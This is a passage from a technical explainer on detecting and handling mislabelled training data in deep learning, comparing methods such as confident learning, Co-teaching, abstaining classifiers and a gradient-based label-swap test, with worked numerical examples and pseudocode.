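Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, measured how much harm these labels do. They gave 20,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 wrong labels that depended on the image. They trained a network on the data and counted a wrong label as learned when the network first predicted it in two successive epochs (passes through the data). They divided the errors into five groups of 4,000, from the earliest learned to the latest,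 and trained a new network on each group together with the 30,000 correctly labelled images. About 12% of the labels were wrong in all five training sets, but the earliest-learned errors lowered test accuracy the most. Even a network that had already trained on the clean images learned these errors faster than the other errors.

The mislabelled images that the model learns early tend to look like the class they are wrongly assigned to. One, for example, shows an aeroplane against the sea and is labelled "ship". In a network's internal representation, 54% of these images were closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of the true one, compared with 5% of the other mislabelled images. The model therefore learns a false pattern from them, such as that a sea background means a ship.

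A mask that acts early in training keeps these labels, since the model's predictions match them. To catch them, Yuan and colleagues' Early Cutting method rechecks the early-learned examples with a later version of the model. It discards an example if its loss is in the top 10%, the model's confidence in its prediction is in the top 20%, and the loss is among the 20% least sensitive to small changes in the image. The first two conditions are close to the masking rule, and the third is meant to spare hard examples with correct labels.

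On CIFAR-10 with 40% image-dependent noise, this step removed 300 more images, 91% of which had wrong labels, and accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.3%. With 40% symmetric noise, it removed 98 images, only 56% of which had wrong labels, and accuracy rose by 0.3 points. These comparisons don't include any measure of variation between runs, and a gain of 1.2 points from removing 300 images is surprisingly large. The complete method also did best on human labels, with 66.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100N compared with 58.6% for the best competitor.

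Early Cutting depends on the later model no longer making the early model's mistake, which requires enough correctly labelled aeroplanes over the sea in the training data. If nearly all of them are labelled "ship", the later model will make the same prediction as the early one. Yuan and colleagues tested the method only on images, and they warn that it could discard valuable examples from rare classes.

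### Finding out which kind of error a data set has

The model's predictions can't distinguish sporadic errors from predictable ones, so the evidence has to come from people. A good first step is to have second annotators label a random sample without seeing the original labels. If errors are sporadic, disagreements will be scattered across classes and inputs. With ten classes, two annotators who each mislabel 5% of inputs at random will disagree on about 10% of inputs and make the same mistake on about 3 in 10,000. Disagreements concentrated in one pair of classes or one kind of input suggest that the errors have a common cause.

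Agreement is harder to interpret. If second annotators from the same pool relabel the 50 Bs, about 95% will come back as A whether the Bs were slips or A is a mistake that annotators make 95% of the time. Returning the inputs to the people who wrote B is more informative, because someone who slipped will usually switch to A, whereas someone who knows the difference will write B again. Annotators with different training or instructions are also useful, because they are less likely to share the mistake.

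An expert can resolve the example by checking ten of the flagged Bs, since they will reject nearly all of them in one case and confirm nearly all in the other. But if every annotator made the mistake, there are no Bs to check, so the expert also has to look at labels that nobody disputes. Held-out accuracy can't replace the expert's review if the test labels share the training labels' errors, as they do in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026).

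A random sample can easily miss a small group. A sample of 400 inputs will contain, on average, four from a group that makes up 1% of the data, but it has a two-thirds chance of containing none from a group that makes up 0.1%. One solution is to reverse Drory and colleagues' method by dividing each class into clusters of similar inputs, using a model that did not train on these labels, and having the expert check a few inputs from each cluster. With ten classes, ten clusters per class and five checks per cluster, the expert would make 500 checks. This will find a shared mistake only if the clusters happen to isolate the affected inputs.

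Experts are not always a neutral standard either. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor, 2023) compared safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations from over 100 crowd raters with ratings from trust and safety experts. The paper notes that people's definitions of safety vary with their identity and with how they read the law. *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) found that disagreements between crowd and experts followed patterns in the structure and content of the dialogue and in the raters' reasons. Such a pattern could mean that the crowd makes a predictable error or that the two groups define the task differently, so a practitioner needs to settle the definition before counting errors.

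With checked labels in hand, the next step is a confusion table, which counts how often each true class received each label. The totals can mislead, so it is important to split them by annotator and by subgroup. Here are two invented cases in which an expert has identified 200 wild boars, 40 of which have the label "pig":

| Boars | Number checked | Labelled "pig" if one annotator doesn't know boars | Labelled "pig" if boar piglets confuse everyone |
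|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 40 | 38 | 8 |
| Other annotators | 160 | 2 | 32 |
| Piglets | 40 | 8 | 38 |
| Adults | 160 | 32 | 2 |

The overall error rate for boars is 20% in both cases. In the first, Annotator 1 is wrong almost every time, but the model can't tell from a photograph who labelled it. To the model, the errors are scattered sporadically across all boars, and the correct label is still the most common one. (This would change if Annotator 1 had labelled all the photographs from one forest.) In the second case, 95% of piglets have the wrong label, and a mask would remove the two piglets labelled correctly.

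When nobody knows which subgroups to check, influence functions can help find candidates. They estimate how much each training example raised or lowered the loss on a particular test example. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), the ten most harmful training images for a misclassified digit all had deliberately switched labels. For a misclassified chest X-ray, three of the ten did. Since 20% of the X-ray labels were wrong, about two would be expected by chance, so this is very weak evidence that the method works on harder data.

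### Remedies for predictable errors

If annotators share a misunderstanding, the instructions should change first. For RVL-CDIP, that would mean a written rule for telling a memo from a letter, with examples of both. Relabelling should come afterwards, since annotators with the old instructions would mostly repeat the old mistake. Relabelling also has to cover the whole affected group, because in the example where B is correct, the 950 undisputed labels are the ones that need changing.

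Relabelling a large group may cost too much. An alternative is to model the noise, using the confusion table from the expert-checked sample as an estimate of $T$. The model predicts the true class, and the training loss compares the recorded label $\tilde{y}$ with what annotators would have written:

$$L = -\log \sum_k p_k\, T_{k\tilde{y}}$$

Suppose annotators always label pigs correctly but label 95% of boars "pig". If 5% of a group of similar photographs are labeled "boar", this loss is lowest when the model is certain that they all show boars. If none are labeled "boar", it is lowest when the model is certain that they all show pigs. Only the few "boar" labels distinguish the two groups, and a mask would remove them, so anyone who intends to model the noise should not mask first.

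This correction needs accurate rates. If the true rate is 95% but the estimate is 90%, the model will give the boars a probability of only 0.5. A single table for each class is also not enough if annotators mislabel piglets but not adults. *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2019) compiles results on CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels randomised. A correction of this type reached 54.7% accuracy, and 31.1% when the rates had to be estimated, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. The figures for the correction come from an earlier paper, so the comparison may not be exact.

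Thulasidasan and colleagues proposed a classifier that can decline to answer. It has one extra output, the probability $a$ of abstaining, and its loss for an example with label $y$ is

$$L = (1-a)\,g + \alpha \log\frac{1}{1-a}, \qquad g = -\log\frac{p_y}{1-a}$$

Here $g$ is the usual cross-entropy, computed as if the abstaining output did not exist. Abstaining reduces the first term and increases the second, and the constant $\alpha$ sets how heavily abstaining is penalized. For a given $g$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $a$ is $-g + \alpha/(1-a)$. The loss is therefore lowest at $a = 1 - \alpha/g$ if $g$ is greater than $\alpha$, and at $a = 0$ otherwise.

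Among similar inputs, the average of $g$ can't fall below the entropy of their labels. If the labels are random over ten classes, the entropy is 2.30, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the classifier abstains with probability 0.78. The probability is 0.18 for the 700/300 split and zero for the 950/50 split. The method detects inputs whose labels are unreliable, but abstaining does not lower its loss where annotators make the same mistake nearly every time.

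Thulasidasan and colleagues added a smudge to 10% of the training images in a ten-class set and randomised the labels of those images, which lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from over 82% to under 75%. Their abstaining classifier learned to decline almost exactly the smudged images, and a new network trained without the declined images was much more accurate. In another test, they randomised the labels of all the monkeys. The classifier abstained on about 80% of the monkeys in the test set, while an ordinary network got only about 20% of them right and was often confident in its wrong answers. They didn't retrain without the declined images this time, because that would have removed monkeys from the training data altogether. Both tests used random labels, so neither shows that abstention works on labels that are consistently wrong.

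The classifier can also clean up sporadic errors. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels randomised, training without the images it abstained on raised accuracy from 85.4% to 90.7%, close to the 91.0% achieved by removing exactly the images with corrupted labels. But with enough training, it memorises random labels like any other network and stops abstaining on them. In the smudge experiment with a fixed $\alpha$, abstention dropped sharply each time the learning rate fell. Thulasidasan and colleagues recommend using the loss on a validation set to decide when to stop training. In their cleaning experiments, they assumed that the labels in that set were correct.

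## Choosing whose prediction to trust, and at what point in training

The abstaining classifier stopped abstaining on randomly labelled examples once it had memorised their labels. Similarly, a model's predictions may confidently contradict a wrong label early in training, but they usually match it by the end. A filter's results therefore depend on which model supplies the predictions and how long it has trained.

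### Why disagreement fades

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how networks learn real data with how they learn random data, which they can only memorise, in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained 100 networks for one epoch each, from different starting weights, and recorded how often the networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, many examples were classified correctly by almost every network or by almost none, presumably because the easy ones fit patterns that other examples share. With random inputs, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple shared patterns first and memorise afterwards.

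A network can fit a sporadic label error only through details specific to that example, because the error contradicts the pattern that other examples share. Predictable errors follow a shared pattern of their own, so the network can learn them early.

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a version of this for a two-layer network that separates two classes. Each input combines a signal shared by its whole class, like the wings on aeroplanes, with a random part unique to that input, like the background behind one plane. A fixed share of the labels, below half, are flipped at random.

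In the first stage the network learns the signal. Every correct label pushes the weights towards the signal and every flipped label pushes them away, while only the example itself pushes them towards its unique part. The paper's simulation has 50 examples per class, about 5 of them with flipped labels. Under its update rule, the signal at first grows roughly eight times as fast as any one example's unique part. At the end of this stage the network assigns every example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones.

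The gradients from correct labels then shrink as the network fits them, while those from wrong labels stay large, and the signal stops growing. In this second stage, the network reduces the remaining loss by memorising what is unique to each mislabelled example.

A real network trained to tell aeroplanes from cars with 20% of labels flipped followed the same course. Its accuracy on the flipped labels fell at first and later climbed to 100%. At epochs 1 and 41, its predictions depended on wings and the outlines of cars, but at epochs 81 and 121 they depended on scattered bits of background. *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* (2024) cites related evidence that the gradients from correct and wrong labels oppose each other at the start of training.

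The theorem guarantees only that, at the end of the first stage, the network gives every correct label a probability of at least 0.5 (a loss of at most $\log 2$) and every wrong label a probability of at most 0.5. The network therefore disputes all the wrong labels, but not necessarily with confidence, and a mask that requires a label probability below 0.01 might catch none of them. The proof also covers only random flips, and it gives no practical way to compute when the first stage ends.

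### How long the useful period lasts

In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues measured how quickly disagreement disappears. They fine-tuned image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and saved copies after 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 epochs. The table shows their results for a vision transformer, as percentages of 5,000 training labels. The last column is for their own test, explained later.

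| Labels | Wrong | Disputed after 2 epochs | Disputed after 40 epochs | Flagged by label-swap test after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregated annotators | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10N, one annotator | 16.5 | 17.7 | 0.1 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric noise | 20.3 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst annotator | 39.4 | 39.5 | 0.6 | 28.9 |
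| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric noise | 58.4 | 61.0 | 1.9 | 54.8 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0.0 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3 | 42.0 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

After two epochs, the share of disputed labels was close to the noise rate on all the noisy sets. After 40 epochs on CIFAR-10, the model disputed between 0% and 1.9% of labels, although 8% to 58% were wrong. Anyone who judged the data by the finished model's predictions would think almost all the labels were correct.

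The number of labels a model flags as wrong can match the number that are wrong even when many of the flagged labels are correct. If $\rho$ is the noise rate, $P$ the precision of the flags and $R$ their recall (the share of wrong labels they catch), the share of all labels that are flagged is $\rho R/P$. This equals the noise rate whenever precision and recall are equal, even if both are poor.

The AUC is a better measure of separation. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. A score that carries no information has an AUC of 0.5. On the worst annotator's labels, the loss had an AUC of 0.98 after 2 epochs and 0.76 after 40.

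Labels can also be checked against the model's predictions too early in training. According to *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025), too short a warm-up before filtering leaves correct labels unlearned, while too long a warm-up lets the model fit the wrong ones. In Food-101N, a set of photographs of 101 dishes labeled from web searches, 19% of the labels were wrong. After two epochs, Li and colleagues' label-swap test flagged 33% to 36% of the labels, and fewer than half of the flags were correct. Many of the mistaken flags were on dishes the model had not learned yet.

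Two epochs is therefore not a general rule. On a set of 10,000 images, where two epochs amount to about 160 updates instead of 780, the model still disputed 27% of labels when 5% were wrong. The network that learned aeroplanes and cars, by contrast, still relied on useful features at epoch 41.

For some errors, there may be no good point in training to trust the model's predictions. Li and colleagues used photographs of 1,000 species and changed 40% of the labels, either to a random species or to a related one. The model learned the related errors while it was still learning the species. After two epochs, it had fitted 0.2% of the random errors but 23% of the related ones, and after five epochs, 5% and 60%.

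### The model in training, or an earlier copy of it

Using predictions from the model being trained takes the least compute, because each training step already produces them. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025), for instance, weights each example using only the predicted probability of its label and the highest probability in the prediction. It needs one additional pass over a validation batch per training batch to tune three parameters.

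The weakness of this choice is that once the model masks a hard but correctly labeled example, it may keep masking that example in every later epoch unless it learns the right answer from similar examples.

An earlier copy of the model avoids part of this problem. A practitioner trains normally, saves a checkpoint before the model memorises many labels, and uses it once to flag suspect labels across the whole data set. This takes some storage and one pass over the data. The flags stay fixed, so later masking cannot reinforce them. On the worst annotator's labels, the loss of the two-epoch checkpoint separated wrong from correct labels better (AUC of 0.98) than the best score Li and colleagues computed from the finished model alone (0.965). But the checkpoint predicts poorly on classes it has barely learned, and it repeats the annotators' predictable errors.

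Filters also differ in whether they compare examples within a batch or across the whole data set. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) notes that batch methods need one pass per example in each epoch and global methods at least two, but that batch methods assume the same noise rate in every batch. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and a filter drops the 25 highest losses from every batch of 128. By chance, the number of errors in a batch will often vary between 17 and 34. With 17 errors, the filter must drop at least 8 correct labels, and with 34 it must keep at least 9 wrong ones. A mask with fixed probability thresholds can drop a different number of examples from each batch.

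### Models trained on other parts of the data

A model cannot have memorised a label it never trained on. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, use this fact in a method with five steps:

1. Split the data into four parts, train a model on three of them and predict the fourth. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class $j$, compute a threshold $t_j$: the average probability the models give to $j$ among the examples labelled $j$.
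3. For each example, find the classes whose probabilities reach their thresholds. If there are several, choose the most probable. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples for each pair of recorded label and chosen class. The examples where the two differ are the suspected errors.
5. Train a new model without the suspected errors, giving extra weight to classes that lost many of their labels to others.

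The class thresholds allow for classes that the models find difficult. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for cats and 0.3 for a rare wildcat. A photograph labelled "cat" and given probabilities of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for wildcat counts as a suspected error even though "cat" is the top answer, whereas the masking rule would keep it.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error if the noise is class-conditional, each label is more common on its own class than on any other, and the predictions are accurate enough. In principle, this includes some predictable errors. For example, a dataset might have equal numbers of pigs and boars, with every pig labelled correctly and 95% of boars labelled "pig". A perfect model of these labels gives "pig" a probability of 1 for pigs and 0.95 for boars. The thresholds are then 0.976 for "pig" and 0.05 for "boar". Every boar falls below the "pig"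 threshold and meets the "boar" threshold, so the method counts them all as boars.

This result is fragile because it needs almost perfect probabilities. The same probabilities could come from pigs in poor light that annotators mistake for boars 5% of the time, and the method would then treat all those pigs as boars. Only the assumption of class-conditional noise rules out this case.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels wrong, Northcutt and colleagues found 91% of the errors, and 78% of the examples they flagged were mislabeled. Removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy from 60.2% to 86.7%. With 70% of labels wrong, accuracy rose only from 27.0% to 32.4%. The cross-validation took about an hour, finding the errors took less than a minute, and retraining took another hour.

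Label errors between similar classes are harder to identify. Li and colleagues tested asymmetric noise, which changes some of a class's labels to one particular similar class. When they changed 40% of the labels in five CIFAR-10 classes, confident learning's precision was 0.77. When they did the same in all 100 CIFAR-100 classes, its precision was 0.56, so 44% of the flagged labels were correct.

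The thresholds help explain the second result. On CIFAR-100 with this noise, perfect predictions would give an image's true class a probability of 0.6 and the partner class 0.4, and every threshold would be 0.52. A model that overestimates the partner class by just 0.12 will therefore flag a correct label. Training on other parts of the data does not help, because those parts contain the same kind of error.

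### A second network

*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks at once, with the same design but different starting weights. From each batch, a network selects the examples on which its loss is smallest, then trains on the examples that the other network selected.

The exchange is meant to make each network less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. If one network wrongly keeps a mislabeled example, the other trains on it but may assign the label a low probability and reject the example in later batches. Two networks with different starting weights make somewhat different mistakes, but they train on the same labels, so both will probably learn any predictable label error.

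The share of each batch that the networks keep at epoch $T$ is

$$R(T) = 1 - \tau \min(T/10,\ 1)$$

where $\tau$ here is the noise rate, not the probability threshold of the masking rule. With 45% noise, the networks drop 4.5% of each batch after one epoch and 45% from the tenth onwards. They keep nearly everything at first because their losses are not yet informative, and drop more as the risk of memorisation grows.

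Han and colleagues compared Co-teaching with self-paced MentorNet, which also selects small losses but does not exchange them between two networks. They used handwritten digits with added errors:

| Noise | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45%, each class to one other class | 56.5% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| 50%, symmetric | 66.1% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| 20%, symmetric | 94.1% | 96.7% | 97.3% |

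Most of the gain came from selecting examples with small losses. The exchange helped most when the errors were concentrated in one wrong class, and added little otherwise. At 20% noise, a method that modelled the noise rates did better than either, reaching 98.8%.

Co-teaching roughly doubles the computation needed for training and requires an estimate of the noise rate. Its results also depend on the schedule for dropping examples. *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) reports that training both networks until they converge, before they start exchanging examples, was more stable than tuning the number of epochs over which the drop rate rises. This seems to conflict with the advice to act before memorisation. A possible explanation is that the networks used a form of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Arpit and colleagues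 found that well-tuned dropout can hinder memorisation without harming learning from real data.

### A reference model from outside

The models discussed so far all learned from the disputed labels or from other labels by the same annotators. A reference model that never trained on any of these labels won't necessarily share the annotators' mistakes. It can be a general pretrained model, or a small model trained on separate data, as in an earlier method that Moturu and colleagues describe.

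The procedure computes the reference model's probabilities for every example, calibrates them on expert-checked labels, and flags the examples whose labels the model confidently disputes. This requires one pass over the data, which takes little compute for a small classifier but much more for a large language model, such as those Nahum and colleagues used.

The reference model makes its own errors, and its classes may be defined differently from the task's. If it was trained on the data set, it may also have memorised the wrong labels. It is unclear how the reference model compares with the other choices. Li and colleagues, for example, left SimiFeat, a detector built on an external pretrained encoder, out of their comparison.

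### Finding errors after the model has memorised them

When only the finished model and its training data are available, the label-swap test from *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* can be used to look for wrong labels in the gradients, where traces of them remain after the model's predictions have changed.

Write $\nabla z_k$ for the gradient of the logit of class $k$ with respect to the weights. The gradient of the loss for label $y$ is

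$$g(y) = \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k - \nabla z_y = -(1-p_y)\left(\nabla z_y - \sum_{k \neq y} \frac{p_k}{1-p_y} \nabla z_k\right)$$

As the model memorises the label, $p_y$ approaches 1 and the factor $1-p_y$ shrinks the whole gradient towards zero. Scores based on the loss or on the gradient's length shrink with it. Dividing by the length removes this factor and leaves the pattern, which shows *which* weights the example would change. Li and colleagues call this pattern the allocation:

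$$q(y) = \frac{|g(y)|}{\lVert g(y) \rVert_1}$$

The test then has four steps:

1. Compute the allocation of every example under its recorded label, using selected weights in the last four blocks of the network.
2. Average the allocations of all examples with the same label.
3. For each example, find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's allocation, and recompute the allocation as if the example had that label.
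4. Flag the example if it fits the new class better than the recorded one. The fit is the similarity to the class's own average minus the highest similarity to any other average.

The allocation of a cat labelled "dog" depends on both the image and the label, so it matches neither the dogs, which look different, nor the cats, which have a different label. Changing the label to "cat" makes it match the other cats, whereas changing the label of a correctly labelled dog makes it fit worse.

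After the model had fitted 99% of the errors in the worst annotator's labels, the test found 72% of them with a precision of 0.97. On CIFAR-100N it found 45% with a precision of 0.96. Looking for labels that disagreed with the model's prediction found at most 1% in both cases. Over eleven noisy settings, the test's average precision was 0.94, against 0.85 for confident learning, but it missed more errors. The test took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while confident learning took about 23 minutes to train its four additional models.

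The results depend heavily on the type of error. With 1,000 species, the test found 97% of the labels that had been changed to a random species but only 49% of those changed to a related one. On CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the human errors between broad groups of classes and 28% of those within a group, such as one kind of tree labeled as another. Under asymmetric noise, its precision was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on CIFAR-100, far above confident learning's, and its recall was 0.86 and 0.64.

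The test is much weaker on text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen language model to classify news articles, 37% of which had wrong labels. The test found about 14% of the errors, and only 2% when the model was the older RoBERTa. On three other text tasks with about 40% label noise, the test flagged 40% to 47% of labels after one epoch, but usually far fewer once the models had memorised the errors. An early checkpoint matters even more for text than for images.

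### What retraining adds to the comparison

High precision is useful only if removing the flagged examples improves the model. Li and colleagues retrained the vision transformer without the examples that each method flagged. As controls, they removed the highest losses of the finished model, and random examples, in the same number as the label-swap test had flagged. The table shows test accuracy in percent:

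| Labels | No removal | Label-swap test | Confident learning | Highest loss | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, worst annotator | 72.1 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 81.0 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-100N | 68.9 | 75.7 | 78.9 | 73.0 | 68.9 |
| Food-101N, web labels | 80.3 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric noise | 48.1 | 94.7 | 94.0 | 75.5 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric noise | 54.1 | 86.9 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 54.8 |
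| Average of 11 settings | 77.3 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 85.8 | 77.5 |

Removing examples at random changed little, so the gains came from which examples were removed, not from the smaller data set. When the labels were clean, retraining without the examples that the label-swap test flagged changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

The two leading methods were level on average. Confident learning did better on all six sets with human or web labels, by 0.1 to 3.2 points, and the label-swap test did better on four of the five sets with symmetric noise. On CIFAR-100N, confident learning had lower precision but removed more of the errors. The wrong labels it caught made up about 28% of the training set, against 20% for the label-swap test. Missing errors evidently did more harm there than losing some correct labels. Li and colleagues did not retrain under asymmetric noise, where confident learning discards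 many more correct labels, or with the flags from an early checkpoint.

### A rule for choosing the model and the moment

The moment comes first, because a late prediction from the model in training is almost useless. The 2025 theory recommends validation accuracy as a guide to when memorisation starts to do harm. If the validation labels have symmetric noise at rate $\rho$ and the model's true accuracy is $a$, the expected measured accuracy is

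$$(1-\rho)\,a + \frac{\rho}{K-1}(1-a)$$

This rises with $a$ as long as $\rho$ is below $1-1/K$, so both accuracies peak at the same time. With predictable errors they may peak at different times, and in that case experts should provide the validation labels.

A practitioner can save checkpoints up to this peak and compare the share of labels each one disputes with the noise rate in a hand-checked sample. A checkpoint that disputes far more labels than are wrong has not learned the task, while one that disputes far fewer has either memorised the errors or learned them as a pattern. Comparing each class separately helps because rare classes take longer to learn. Checking some of the disputed labels by hand also helps, because many of them may be correct even when the overall share matches the noise rate.

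The choice of model then depends on the errors and the budget:

- **Mostly sporadic errors, one training run:** use the checkpoint that passes these checks, and keep its flags fixed when training again.
- **Human labels, and enough computing time for several more runs:** use confident learning, but check its precision on pairs of similar classes before discarding anything.
- **Filtering has to happen during training, and the noise rate is known:** use Co-teaching, or mask with the model's own predictions after a warm-up if a second network is too expensive.
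- **Only a finished model is available:** use the label-swap test, and treat the share it flags as a rough minimum for the noise rate, since it misses many errors between similar classes.
- **Predictable errors:** use a reference model that did not learn from these annotators, and have experts check a sample of its disagreements.

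## Choosing what to do with a flagged example

When a model confidently disputes a label, the training program can leave the example out for one step or for good, reduce its influence, change the label, or send the example to a person. These options differ mainly in the gradient the example contributes at that step and at later ones.

### What each option does to the gradient

Suppose someone accidentally labelled a photograph of a cat "dog". In a ten-class task, the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.001, and divides the rest evenly among the other eight classes.

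| Action | Gradient at the logits | Length now | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train as usual | $p - e_{dog}$ | 1.406 | Shrinks as the model memorises "dog" |
| Mask for one step | 0 | 0 | The program decides again |
| Remove permanently | 0 | 0 | Always 0 |
| Soft weight of 0.1 | $0.1\,(p - e_{dog})$ | 0.141 | Depends on the weight |
| Replace the label with the model's answer | $p - e_{cat}$ | 0.011 | Pulls back towards "cat" if the prediction drifts |
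| Send to a person | 0 while waiting | 0 | Full gradient for the label the person chooses |

Masking the example has almost the same effect in this step as relabelling it with the model's own answer, because the model already predicts "cat". The two differ later if training on other examples moves the prediction away from "cat", since the new label pulls it back and a masked example does not. Relabelling therefore helps if the photograph shows a cat and does harm if it shows a dog.

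A soft weight shrinks an example's gradient without changing its direction. With a weight of 0.1, ten passes through the data push the model towards "dog" about as much as one ordinary pass, so the weight delays memorisation but may not prevent it.

Only a human reviewer adds new information. If the reviewer confirms that the animal is a dog, the example returns to training with a gradient close to the maximum.

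### Pseudocode for a one-step mask

```text
for step, (ids, x, y) in enumerate(batches):
    n = number of examples in the batch
    p = softmax(model(x))            # one row per example
    p_label = probability of each example's label y
    loss = -log(p_label)
    weight = 1 for every example

    if step >= warmup_steps:
        entropy = -sum over classes of p * log(p)
        flagged = examples with p_label < tau and entropy < delta
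        masked = the floor(cap * n) flagged examples with the
                 lowest p_label, or all of them if there are fewer
        weight[masked] = 0
        log step, id, label, top answer, p_label, entropy and
            whether masked, for every flagged example

    update the model with the gradient of sum(weight * loss) / n
```

The warm-up should last until the model has learned the task well enough for its disagreements with the labels to be informative. The checkpoint comparison in the previous section can show when this happens. Dividing by $n$ rather than by the number of examples kept leaves the influence of each kept example unchanged.

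The cap limits the damage when the thresholds are wrong or the model becomes overconfident. With 5% sporadic errors and batches of 128, a cap of 10% lets the program mask up to 12 examples per batch, and only about one batch in a hundred contains more than 12 errors. If the program often reaches the cap, it is probably masking correctly labeled examples.

The log shows which examples the program masks in every epoch, which classes lose the most examples, and which labels a person should check first.

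### One batch under three rules

The following invented batch compares the hard mask with two alternatives. The first is an entropy weight, $w = H(p)/\log K$, which is near 0 when the model is certain and 1 when all classes are equally likely. Some methods apply such weights to individual tokens when fine-tuning language models. The second is small-loss selection, which here drops the two examples with the highest losses because two of the five labels are wrong. The mask uses the earlier thresholds of 0.01 for the label's probability and 0.1 for the entropy.

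| Photograph and label | Label correct? | Probability on label | Loss | Entropy | Hard mask | Entropy weight | Small-loss selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, "car" | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Cat, "dog" | No | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Hairless cat, "cat" | Yes | 0.005 | 5.30 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Blurred frog, "frog" | Yes | 0.004 | 5.52 | 1.52 | 1 | 0.66 | 0 |
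| Aeroplane over the sea, "ship" | No | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |

All three rules suppress the slip but not the aeroplane, because the model has learned to classify the aeroplane as a ship. The rules differ in how they treat the hard correct examples. The mask drops the hairless cat, which the model confidently classifies as a dog, but keeps the frog, for which the model's prediction is uncertain. Small-loss selection keeps the cat and drops the frog, because it ignores entropy and the frog's loss is slightly higher. It also drops two examples from every batch, however many labels are wrong.

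The entropy weight does not depend on the label, so it also shrinks the gradient from the car, but this matters little because that gradient is already small. More seriously, the weight on the mislabelled cat rises as the model starts to memorise "dog". When the prediction reaches 50% for each animal, the weight is 0.30, and the weighted gradient has grown from 0.05 to 0.21. The program should treat the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by making the model more certain of wrong answers.

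### Losses that ignore extreme examples

Statisticians had a similar idea long before deep learning. The average of 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60 is 20, which is far from four of the five measurements. An *M-estimator* minimises $\sum_i \rho(r_i)$, where the residual $r_i$ measures how far observation $i$ is from the estimate. If $\rho$ becomes flat beyond some residual, observations with larger residuals don't influence the estimate. In this example, such an estimator can give 10 because the 60 has no effect.

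Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels*, apply this to training by using each example's loss $L$ as its residual. One of their functions is $\log(1+L+L^2/2)$, which multiplies the ordinary gradient by

$$\frac{1+L}{1+L+L^2/2}$$

The factor is 0.56 at a loss of 2.30 and 0.25 at a loss of 6.91. It is zero for losses above a cutoff. The cutoff is the mean of the losses at or below the median, plus three standard deviations, so finding it doesn't require knowing the noise rate.

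This cutoff can become very strict once a network fits most of its data. If the lower half of the losses is spread evenly between 0 and 0.02, the cutoff is 0.027, and the rule drops every example whose label the network gives a probability below 0.973.

Another approach builds the cutoff into the loss function. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, start from

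$$L_q = \frac{1-p_y^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla_z L_q = p_y^{\,q}\,(p - e_y)$$

where $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes cross-entropy. At $q=1$ it is proportional to the mean absolute error, which resists noise but learns slowly. On clean CIFAR-100, 2,000 epochs with the mean absolute error reached 38.3% accuracy at best, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven epochs. With their choice of $q=0.7$, the factor $p_y^{\,q}$ is 0.96 for a label with a probability of 0.95, 0.20 for one with 0.1 and 0.008 for one with 0.001.

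The truncated version replaces $L_q$ with a constant wherever $p_y \le k$, so the gradient there is zero. Zhang and Sabuncu set $k=0.5$. This is a hard mask without the entropy condition, and it drops both the hairless cat and the frog. It would drop nearly everything at the start of training, so Zhang and Sabuncu first trained on all the data, for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 80 on CIFAR-100. After that, they reselected the examples to drop every ten epochs, using the model with the best validation accuracy so far.

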